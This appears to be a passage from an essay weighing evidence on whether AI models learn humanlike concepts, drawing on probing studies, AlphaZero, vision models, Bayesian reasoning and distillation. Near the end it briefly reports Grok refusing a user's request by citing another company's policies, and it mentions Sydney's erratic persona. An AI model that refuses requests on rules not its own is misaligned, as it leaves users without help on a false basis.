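The repeating pattern at intervals of 2, 5 and 10 survived all of these changes, even the last, which left only the overall frequency of each number. The usable groups required more than those frequencies. A transformer made fair progress toward forming them from the words around a single number, did better when it could relate several numbers to each other, and did better still with longer context. Even when it could never relate one number to another, the transformer scored 45.0, so it extracted more than Word2Vec, a simpler program that scored 29.3 when trained on the original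 text.

The differences also affected how quickly the models learned a new task. When the researchers then trained two of these transformers on addition, the one previously trained on the original text learned considerably faster than the one previously trained on random numbers.

### Learning the same groups from addition

Models can also learn these groups without ordinary writing. Fu and colleagues trained new transformers only on addition problems with numbers of up to nine digits. Llama 3's vocabulary splits long numbers into three-digit pieces, so the model has to produce the answer one piece at a time. If the last pieces of the two numbers are 700 and 600, it has to write 300 and carry 1. To do this, it has to find the remainder after dividing by 1,000, which also determines the remainders after dividing by 2, 5 and 10. These models scored nearly 100 on all three, with either optimiser.

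The result was different when every number and every sum fitted into a single token. No carrying was needed, so the model could learn the answers without finding remainders. The patterns varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights, and the scores stayed near chance.

The researchers then changed the number system. Models trained on addition in base 10 learned remainders for 2, 5 and 10, while models trained in base 15 learned them for 3, 5 and 15, and models trained in base 16 learned none. Fu and colleagues explain this by how each base factors. Finding the remainder after dividing by 10 can be split into separate problems for 2 and 5, and 15 can be split into 3 and 5, but 16 can't be split this way because its only prime factor is 2.

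So a model can learn these groups without reading any prose, if the task requires them. This counts against the view that models share the groups only because they read the same web pages. But the intervals of 2 and 5 still depend on people counting in tens, and changing that convention changed the concepts the models learned.

### Training on different languages

Models trained on different languages share no training sentences and very few words. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of BERT, one trained only on English, one only on Chinese and one only on French. They gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language, about 1,650 matching sentences.

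The researchers used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best lined up each pair of models. On the other half, the correlation between the aligned representations averaged 0.115 after allowing for the similarity between untrained models. It rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers. English and French were generally more similar to each other than either was to Chinese.

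This agreement is weak, but shared words and sentences can't explain it. A broader form of the shared-text explanation still can, because people who write in Chinese and French are interested in many of the same things, and large collections of text in different languages may also contain translations of the same material. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) offers one account of how this could work, in which sentences come from upper-level rules that all languages share and lower-level rules specific to each language. Models of different languages then come to represent the shared upper level in similar ways.

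Zada and colleagues also had brain recordings of 113 people listening to the book in their native language. They fitted formulas that predicted a listener's brain activity from the model for the listener's language, then compared the predictions with the brain activity of people who had heard the book in another language. The predictions worked in nearly all the same brain regions and were only slightly less accurate. Zada and colleagues infer that speakers of different languages share a representation of meaning. Simpler properties of the text might also contribute. A long sentence usually stays long in translation, and sentence length explained much of the success of earlier brain comparisons.

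Whether models train on the same documents seems to matter little, even within one language. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared English-only models with models that had also learned a second language. Training the two kinds of model on separate English documents instead of the same ones did not consistently make their representations of English more or less alike. Models appear to learn regularities found throughout a language, which any large sample will contain. Consistent with this, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tracked how closely models' predictions followed the frequencies of short word sequences during training, and found similar phases across different architectures, datasets and sizes.

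### Stories and computer code

Different collections of human prose are quite alike, so switching to computer code is a bigger change. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 small models with the same design and vocabulary. Five learned from simple English stories. The other 20 learned from programs in Python or C, or from the same C programs translated into assembly or machine code, which are closer to what a processor runs.

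Parra gave the same English sentences to models of one transformer design, some trained on English and others on code. In the later layers, the five English models had an average CKA of 0.90 with each other, but only about 0.5 with the code models. Two untrained networks scored 0.67. C and assembly were the most similar pair of code types, at 0.62, which makes sense because those models had learned from the same programs. If models resembled each other mainly because of their design, the English and code models should have been alike too, so these results are good evidence against that explanation, at least for this design.

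Parra also tested how well each model predicted the brain activity of people reading or listening to English. The scores are correlations between predicted and actual activity, so they can be compared only within the same row of the table.

| Set of brain recordings | Untrained | Code | English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute 2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
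| Blank 2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko 2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Models trained on English scored clearly higher than models trained on code on the first two sets of recordings, but no higher on the other two. Models trained on code scored about the same as untrained ones. This was true of the Python models even though their training files contained 98% of the different words in the Pereira sentences, so having seen the words wasn't enough to raise the scores.

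Parra also replaced every content word in the stories with an invented word, using the same replacement each time the word appeared. The new stories had the same co-occurrence statistics as the originals but almost no familiar vocabulary. Models trained on them matched the recordings about as well as models trained on the original stories (0.115 compared with 0.107). Shuffling the word order made no detectable difference either. These results fit the idea that the match depends on which words occur together, though Parra leaves open whether those patterns are enough to produce it.

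The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the models went through the Python files almost seven times but saw only about a third of the assembly code. The recordings also come from people processing English, so they can't show whether code teaches a model other kinds of humanlike concepts.

### Separating data, task and design

Pythia and Mamba, whose features matched closely, learned from the same text and had the same training task, predicting the next token. Nearly all language models share this task, so it is hard to tell how much of their agreement comes from it. Vision models are more useful for testing the task's effect because researchers have trained them in several quite different ways.

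Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image collections to test whether models that are similar on one kind of image are also similar on another. For example, if model A is more like B than C when processing photographs of flowers, the same might be true for medical scans. The pattern mostly held, with an average correlation of 0.76 across all pairs of collections.

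The training task made the clearest difference. The relationships were most stable for models trained on images alone and least stable for those trained with category labels. Models that learned to match images with captions had the most similar representations, whatever their design. Transformers did not differ significantly from convolutional networks, an older design for vision, and model size mattered less than the training task.

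This is mildly encouraging for the shared-process explanation, which requires that a system's concepts depend on how it learns. But Ciernik and colleagues could not separate the effect of the training task from that of the data, because only the image-caption models had used the very largest datasets, and every model trained on one of the other large collections had learned from labels. They also measured how stable agreement was from one collection of images to another, not what causes agreement. No people took part, so a task that makes vision models agree with each other may not make them humanlike.

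Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effects of design and data by comparing four language models from four companies, each trained on different data. Three read text in one direction only, while the fourth, FLAN-T5, has an encoder that uses the words on both sides. By CKA, the one-directional models' representations were more similar to each other (0.16 to 0.42) than to FLAN-T5's (0.11 at most), which suggests that design matters more than the source of the data. The nearest-neighbour scores did not confirm this, because the range among the one-directional models (0.19 to 0.43) largely overlapped with the range between them and FLAN-T5 (0.10 to 0.40).

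Four models are too few to settle the matter. FLAN-T5 also learned by a different task from the others, so the low CKA scores might reflect that instead. The most useful finding may be a side result, the comparison with untrained models. On this study's short lists of words, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 had nearest-neighbour scores of 0.18 to 0.30, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for untrained versions. Usama and Chang had found the opposite, but with long problems that share many words. The pairs in these lists shared little wording, so the contrast fits the suggestion that untrained networks agree mainly about wording.

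### Whether everything converges on language

In May 2026, Zhang, Shao and colleagues claimed in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* that models trained on images or three-dimensional shapes, without any text, converge towards the structure of language as they improve. The name refers to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the limits of his language were the limits of his world.

Zhang and colleagues used a measure of agreement that can reveal a direction. Most measures can't, because they give the same result whichever model comes first. To test vision against language, they start from an item, find its ten nearest neighbours in the language model, then look up those neighbours' neighbours in the vision model. The item passes if it appears in the final list. They then repeat the test with the models swapped.

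Starting with neighbours in the language model worked 57.7% of the time, compared with 56.6% for neighbours in the vision model. The difference was only about one percentage point, but it was in the same direction for 530 of 638 pairs of models. For three-dimensional shapes and language, the difference was three points.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as movement towards language. However, they also show with artificial data that the difference can arise because one set of points is more tightly packed than the other, and language representations were among the most tightly packed. The difference also did not grow with model size, though it should have if better models were moving closer to language. The largest difference, 4.6 points, was between three-dimensional shapes and images, neither of which is language. The result is consistent enough to need an explanation, but tighter packing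 seems sufficient to explain it.

### What word counts leave for the learner

Simple word vectors give a rough idea of how much word counts alone can explain. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama 2, and many people took the probes' success as a sign that the model contained a map and a timeline. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the test with simple word vectors.

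For nearly 40,000 places, the word vectors accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in coordinates. For a similar number of historical figures, they accounted for 42% to 57% of the variation in year of death. Probes on Llama 2 had done considerably better, accounting for up to 91%. But Barenholtz found that most of this advantage came from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within a country or century, none of the representations gave a good ordering of places or people.

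Part of the difference came from names. A vector for "Paris" mixes every use of the word, including Paris in Texas and people called Paris. When Barenholtz used vectors that Wikipedia's links had already tied to a particular place or person, they predicted coordinates as well as a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and year of death as well as a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The language models had to infer from the name which Paris was meant, which is a real ability, but much of the information about location was already in the associations between words in the text.

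Word vectors could also usually identify which of twelve emotions a character felt in stories that never named the emotion. Stories about grief share many words besides "grief", so leaving that word out doesn't hide the subject.

These results are lower bounds, because a better record of word associations might explain more of what language models do. Barenholtz tested only what a probe can read, not what the models use to produce their answers. But the number experiments show that word counts sometimes explain much less than a transformer learns. Fu and colleagues also tested existing models of very different sizes. Scores for remainders after dividing by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect in all of them, including GPT-2. Scores for remainders after dividing by 7, which decimal notation doesn't reveal, were at or near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and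 scored 84. So at least one model has learned a grouping that is far from obvious in how people write numbers. The cause isn't certain, because the models differ in their training data as well as their size.

Text explains a large share of the match for broad categories of familiar things, and quite simple learners can recover these categories from it. More capable learners can also separate the meanings of ambiguous words, combine weak clues from long stretches of text and organise the results for use in later steps. These abilities depend on the learner's design, task and optimiser, and so far researchers have found them in transformers and in several networks that work quite differently.

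### How the world gets into the text

Explaining a concept by word counts doesn't explain why the words have those counts. People write "ski" near "December" because that is when snow falls in much of the world. The months form a circle in text partly because the Earth goes round the Sun. The shared-text and shared-world explanations may therefore both be right about the months, since they describe different stages of the same process.

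The night sky is a clearer case because people did not arrange the stars. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the mathematics behind the circle of months to other shapes, including spheres. They used word counts from four old astronomy books, only 131,000 tokens in total, to compute vectors for the objects in the sky. The vectors placed the objects roughly where they really are, with a typical error of about 47 degrees, which is large but significantly better than chance. The representations in five of seven large language models had the same kind of spherical structure, but sharper.

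Text also contains structure that comes from people. In the Wikipedia data, the smooth curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars because people have written far more about those years. A model trained on this text learns a timeline distorted by human interest. Storan and colleagues found that vectors derived from the chords of 371 chorales by Johann Sebastian Bach reproduced the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how musical keys are related. That circle reflects how composers write music at least as much as it reflects anything about sound. A regular geometric shape therefore isn't enough to show that the structure came from the world.

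A system that never read human writing might still learn that the seasons form a cycle, or where the stars are, if it could observe them. But it would have no reason to learn the kinks at the world wars, or to group numbers by their last digit unless it used base 10. Most concepts probably reflect both structure in the world and human interests and conventions.

Comparisons between models trained on large amounts of human text can't separate these sources very well. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that models at today's scale can't be trained on completely independent data, and that how to separate shared data from shared structure in the world is an open question. Smaller learners can help because researchers can control exactly what these learners observe, including whether they see any human writing.

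## Comparing learners that had different data from ours

If a learner that has never seen human writing still forms concepts like ours, shared text can't be the whole cause of the match. Every such learner still has some human influence, since people invented chess and choose what to photograph. It is harder to tell whether the match comes from a shared world or a shared way of learning, and how much each case helps depends on how differently from people the learner works.

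### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program that DeepMind trained without any human games. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for every move and a forecast of the game's result, and a search through possible moves uses both to look ahead. AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself. Gradient descent then moves the network's probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its forecasts towards the actual results. Its designers gave it the rules and a way to encode the board, but no advice about good play.

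McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They treated a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complex ones, such as king safety, came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose evaluation rules were written by people. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own. They trained linear probes to predict each concept from the activations in every layer, at many points in AlphaZero's training. The probes were trained on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested on another 30,000.

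A probe might succeed just because the answer is easy to read off the board, so the researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights. For many concepts, both kinds of probe did badly. Probes on AlphaZero began to improve rapidly after about 32,000 of its million training steps. In a longer 2021 version of the paper, a probe for Stockfish's overall score accounted for more than 75% of the variation in that score from step 64,000 onwards. So the network's design alone can't explain the match for these concepts.

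McGrath and colleagues also checked whether AlphaZero's forecasts reflected the value of the pieces. They fitted a formula that used only the difference between the two players' piece counts:

forecast ≈ tanh(w₁ × pawn difference + w₂ × knight difference + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. After 128,000 steps, the values were close to those that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns and a queen nine.

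Shared text can't explain this, because AlphaZero wasn't trained on any text. The shared-world explanation gets the most support, although the "world" here is only the rules of chess. A queen in the middle of an empty board can reach 27 squares and a knight only 8, so valuing queens more should help any system that learns to predict the results of games.

AlphaZero gives less support to the shared-process explanation. It learned the value of pieces first, and mobility and king safety later, much as people do. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, noticed a similar order when he compared games between successive versions, before he had seen the other results. But a player who keeps giving away pieces usually loses before subtler advantages can matter, so almost any learner that improves gradually would probably learn piece values first.

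AlphaZero's experience was also very unlike a person's. It trained for a million steps on 4,096 positions each, or about 4 billion positions including repeats. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would see around 15 million positions. AlphaZero's choice of openings also narrowed with training, from treating all 20 possible first moves as about equally good to favoring some of them. In recorded human games, one first move dominated until 1800 and the choice widened later. The comparison of openings is uneven, because it compares one learner with five centuries of mostly expert players.

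AlphaZero is therefore a fairly good example of a different learner reaching similar concepts. However, it still learned by gradient descent from its own experience, which on Pope's mapping resembles lifetime learning more than natural selection.

When a chess position has more than one good move, accidents of training seem to determine which one AlphaZero prefers. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply a similar probability. The differences are in details that matter less, as with human and octopus eyes.

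The overlap between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones was also incomplete. Probes could barely recover some concepts, especially ones about pawns, and most of the patterns the researchers found in the later layers remain unexplained. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero as it improved, then harder as it improved further. All the test positions came from human games, so the overlap might be smaller in the positions AlphaZero reaches when it plays itself.

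### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They represented a concept as a list of numbers v, with one number for each activation in a layer. From a given position, AlphaZero's search compares many possible continuations. The researchers looked for a v that fits the chosen continuation at least as well as a worse one at every step t:

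v · z(chosen, t) ≥ v · z(worse, t)

Here z is the list of activations at that step. For example, if AlphaZero keeps choosing lines that make its pieces more active, v should pick out piece activity. Of the lists v that met this condition, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero.

Many of the resulting concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the final version, trained it on positions illustrating a concept, and checked whether it improved on new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

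Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's answers and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The study had only four players and no comparison group, and the players may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves.

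In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn's new position weakens Black's king enough that White can later give up a queen for a knight and a bishop. Players already knew each of these ideas, but not this combination.

This counts against the view that every good learner ends up with exactly our concepts. It fits the prediction in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* that the pressure to fit the world could eventually lead stronger systems away from our concepts. "Alien" seems too strong for concepts that a grandmaster can learn from a few examples, but the researchers had kept only concepts that were easy to teach to another network. The discarded 97.6% may have included both noise and real concepts that are much harder to teach.

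Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, argue for a wider divergence between human and AI concepts. They studied a grandmaster-level chess transformer that did not learn through self-play. Their best probes detected human concepts such as control of the centre with about 80% to 85% accuracy in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18, and they describe the deeper layers as alien.

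A less dramatic explanation is that the network either used the information and then dropped it or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. McGrath and colleagues suggested this after seeing similar falls for some concepts in AlphaZero. The last layers have to choose a move, and they can do that without keeping a label for every feature of the board. Lomasov and colleagues' tests on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, are better evidence of a real difference. Accuracy for one concept, a well-supported knight, fell from 84% to 72%, which suggests that the model's version of it depends partly on familiar arrangements.

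### Networks trained on photographs, satellite images and cells

Image networks are a closer test of everyday concepts than chess. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained three copies of a vision model called DINOv3 from scratch, each on 10 million images. One learned from everyday photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. All three had the same design, learning method and length of training, and none used captions or labels.

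The researchers compared the models with brain recordings of people looking at everyday photographs. They calculated brain scores much like those used for language models, and checked whether a model's early and late layers matched early and late stages of processing in the brain. Training on any of the three kinds of image improved all these measures, but training on photographs produced the best match. This advantage appeared in most of the regions they examined, including V1, the first part of the cortex to process what we see.

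Training a network on satellite and microscope images made it somewhat more brainlike, even though no brain evolved to see such scenes or grew up seeing them. Raugel and colleagues attribute this to simple patterns that occur in all sorts of images, and find the partial match mainly in early visual areas. This supports the shared-world explanation, though a closer match seems to require images of the part of the world people live in. The model trained on photographs also had an advantage in the test, because the people in the scanner were looking at similar photographs.

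The three models all used the same learning method, so it can't explain the differences between them. The learning method and the models' design could still explain part of what they have in common. A large DINOv3 model had an average correlation with brain activity of 0.03 before training and 0.09 afterwards, so some of the match needed no learning.

In early visual areas, a network's design may account for most of its similarity to the brain. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that an untrained network matched macaque V1 better than any of the trained ones did, although this was not true of higher visual areas. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) found that training with labels improved predictions of V1 only modestly over random weights, and that hand-designed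 filters that detect edges of different widths and angles predicted V1 much better than learned networks did. However, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) shows that the ranking can change with how researchers standardise the networks' activity before comparing it. Shared architecture is therefore a plausible explanation for similar representations of edges, but much less so for concepts such as "dog" or "chair".

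Evidence about higher-level concepts favours a shared world as the explanation for similar representations. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found that the dimensions most networks shared best matched the human brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) also found that the more a model's dimensions appeared in other models, the better it predicted people's odd-one-out choices, with a correlation of 0.76.

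Photographs still reflect human choices. People put the object they care about in the middle of the frame, and take far more pictures of faces than of gravel. Raugel and colleagues' photographs came from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, whose builders had searched for pictures of named categories. A network trained on such a collection could learn what people find worth distinguishing without any text. Satellite and microscope images reflect these choices much less, and training on them produced a weaker match. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from losing the photographer's choices and how much from losing the ordinary human view of the world. Video from a camera on a child's head would help separate the two, because it would keep the human view without a photographer deciding what to include.

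Raugel and colleagues also offer some evidence for a shared process. During training, DINOv3 came to match early visual areas first and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, much later. The areas it matched last tended to be those that expand most between infancy and adulthood, with a correlation of 0.88. This order is more informative than a match between finished concepts, but it could have a simpler explanation. A network has to detect edges before it can combine them into objects, so most layered learners would probably follow this order. The brain recordings also came only from adults, so they don't show when children acquire the same representations.

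### Child-sized amounts of text

Researchers can also make a model's data more like a child's by training the model on fewer words. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. A child would take about 100,000 years to hear a trillion words at ten million words a year.

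The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train good language models on a realistic amount of text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its main tracks, which limit training text to 10 million or 100 million words. Other tracks are for models that learn from images or by interacting with a larger model.

Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* that models could predict people's brain responses after a developmentally realistic amount of training, so the match doesn't depend on having read more than anyone could in a lifetime. The earlier doubts about brain scores still apply. If the match mostly reflects the meanings of individual words, as *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* concludes,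 a model may need only a modest amount of text to achieve it.

These results remove an objection to the shared-process explanation but give it little direct support. If models needed trillions of words to form humanlike representations, they would clearly be learning very differently from children. Success with 100 million words makes a similar process possible, but competitions select for methods that work, whether or not children learn that way. Models also usually train on at least a thousand times as many words as children encounter, and that gap still needs explaining. Children may need fewer words because they also see, touch and ask questions, and because they start with useful biases. If so, the learning itself could be similar, but we can't infer that from the amount of text alone.

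Small training sets don't test the shared-text explanation either, because people still wrote every word. A model trained only on old books would have the same problem. It might lack the concept of a computer, but the people who wrote those books would have sorted dogs and chairs much as we do. Synthetic text from another language model passes on human concepts indirectly. Synthetic data without prose are more useful, as in the models trained only on addition, but they cover very few concepts.

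### What people blind from birth know about colour

People blind from birth show that language can teach a great deal about a concept even when the relevant sense is missing. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. They can also reason about what causes an object to have its colour. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

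The differences between blind and sighted people's concepts are just as informative. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* summarises research in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when asked to sort them into groups. In another study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Knowledge of colour also depends on the kind of object. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about bananas and stop signs than about manufactured objects whose colour serves no purpose. People have more reason to mention that stop signs are red than to mention the colour of a particular mug.

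Language models show a similar split between comparing colours and using them to sort objects. This supports the shared-text explanation for colour, since language seems able to convey how colours relate to one another without making colour a natural way to sort things. A text-only model's failure to sort by colour is also not good evidence that it learns differently from us, because people with ordinary human brains show much the same gap.

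## Weighing the evidence between the analogies

Learners can pick up humanlike concepts from human writing, from photographs or from the rules of chess. How strongly this supports the human-learning analogy depends on how likely the same results would be under the evolution analogy. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the calculations below use invented values for illustration.

### The same finding with and without the training text

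Suppose someone thinks humanlike concepts have a probability of 0.9 if the human-learning analogy is right and 0.2 if the evolution analogy is right. Researchers then find humanlike concepts in language models. The Bayes factor is

0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5

Even odds become 4.5 to 1, and 4.5 ÷ 5.5 is about 82%. That is a large shift for one finding.

But 0.2 is a reasonable figure only for AI systems in general, and these systems learned from human writing. Suppose an evolution-like process would produce humanlike concepts 80% of the time when it had human text to work on and 5% of the time when it didn't, and that one in five conceivable AI systems learns from human text. The average is then

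0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2

So someone could sincerely hold the figure of 0.2 and still expect language models in particular to have humanlike concepts. For them the right comparison is

0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125

and even odds become only 53%.

The second calculation is the right one because everyone already knew what the models had learned from. Let C be the finding of humanlike concepts, T the use of human training text, H the human-learning analogy and E the evolution analogy. Then

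P(C and T | H) ÷ P(C and T | E) = [P(T | H) ÷ P(T | E)] × [P(C | T, H) ÷ P(C | T, E)]

Developers chose human text because there was a lot of it, and they would have done so whichever analogy was right. The first bracket is therefore about 1, and only the second can change the odds. If we left out the text, we could mistake its influence on the models' concepts for evidence in favor of one analogy.

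Nearly everything depends on how often an evolution-like process would learn human concepts from human text:

| Probability under the evolution analogy, given human text | Bayes factor | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 50% |

A large factor requires a number near the top of the table. To defend that number, someone would have to argue that such a process could go through trillions of words of human writing and usually miss the concepts in it. That is hard to believe when even GloVe, a simple word-vector program, recovers the broad categories.

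A more specific finding could also produce a larger factor. Many kinds of learner might sort animals roughly as people do, but few would acquire distinctions in the same order as children, make the same mistakes, and need no more speech than a child hears. If this combination had a probability of 0.3 under the human-learning analogy and 0.05 under the evolution analogy, finding it would favor the human-learning analogy by a factor of 6. It would be much more surprising than humanlike categories under both analogies, but also much better evidence for deciding between them.

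Humanlike concepts can also be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's item 33, which says that an AI's thoughts aren't built from our concepts. Item 33 was partly about GPT-3, so it already took human training text into account. If humanlike concepts have a probability of 0.2 when item 33 is true and 0.8 when it's false, finding them counts against it by four to one. But Yudkowsky didn't derive item 33 from evolution, so someone can reject it and keep the evolution analogy.

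### Counting the mismatches

Models also differ from people in some ways, and those differences should count as evidence too. Joe Carlsmith complains that some people treat AI systems' failures as strong evidence but learn nothing from their successes. His example is Sydney, the erratic early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. If Sydney was evidence that AI systems are alien, then later chatbots that don't behave like Sydney are evidence against that view.

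The two updates needn't be the same size, though. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for humanlike concepts, the probabilities of *not* finding them are 0.1 and 0.2. That would be a factor of 0.5, and even odds would fall to 33%. A failure would move opinion by about 17 percentage points, while a success moves it by 3. This is fair because both analogies led us to expect success, so a failure would have been more of a surprise. Someone who starts at even odds expects a success 85% of the time, and the possible results average out:

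0.85 × 52.9% + 0.15 × 33.3% = 50%

So a success can count for little, but it can't count for nothing if a failure would have counted for something.

The mismatches found between models and people don't clearly favour either analogy. Text-only models tend not to sort objects by colour, but most people who are blind from birth don't either. Models are poor at judging which birds are typical, and this looks more like a real difference from people. But nobody used the evolution analogy to predict that models would separate birds from furniture but not treat a robin as more typical than a penguin. Without a reason to expect this pattern more under one analogy than the other, the factor is close to 1.

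### Ten models are not ten observations

Many language models show roughly the same broad categories, but each model may not be a separate confirmation. If ten models were independent and each gave a factor of 1.125, the combined factor would be 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2, which would raise a probability of 50% to 76%. If each gave a factor of 4.5, even odds would become 3.4 million to one, a result extreme enough to give reason to doubt that the models can be treated as independent.

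Statisticians have a standard correction for measurements that aren't independent. Suppose n measurements each have variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

If the measurements were independent, it would be σ² ÷ n. The *effective number* is how many independent measurements would give an average with the same variance as the correlated ones:

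effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten models correlated at 0.9, the effective number of models is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.1. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation. A thousand such models would still count as about 1.1. Ten models correlated at 0.5 would count as 1.8, and ten correlated at 0.1 as 5.3.

As a rule of thumb, we can raise the Bayes factor for one model to the power of the effective number. That gives 1.125 to the power of 1.1, or about 1.14, so even odds still become a probability of about 53%.

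For language models, the ρ in this formula should measure how far their results share causes other than the one we are testing. This isn't the same as CKA or any other score for agreement between models. Ten thermometers might agree because they are all accurate or because they are all above the same radiator. In the second case they would share an error, so ten readings would be hardly better than one. The figure of 0.9 is a guess, but there are good reasons to think the true figure is high.

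### Shared web pages and borrowed answers

Pythia and Mamba, whose features matched closely, were trained on the same collection of text. Other developers have also used overlapping collections. OpenAI took 60% of GPT-3's training mix from the web archive Common Crawl, and Meta took 82% of the mix for its first LLaMA models from Common Crawl and a cleaned-up collection based on it.

Removing the shared pages wouldn't make the models independent, since training on separate English documents made no consistent difference in *Double Trouble*.

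Models also learn from one another's output, sometimes by accident. In December 2023, xAI's Grok refused a user's request, citing OpenAI's policies. An xAI engineer explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that some had ended up in Grok's training data.

In *distillation*, developers deliberately train one model on another model's outputs. For example, a developer might send a strong model thousands of questions and train a weaker model to reproduce its answers. If the strong model groups tomatoes with vegetables, the weaker one will probably learn to do the same, and their matching answers are then closer to one independent observation than to two.

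In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation can be a legitimate research technique, but describe it as the core of these companies' strategy.

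For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found further evidence of the practice. The documents show increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, as China tries to offset tighter US limits on its access to chips. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have also built products on top of Chinese open models. A sample of five American and five Chinese models therefore does not represent two separate traditions.

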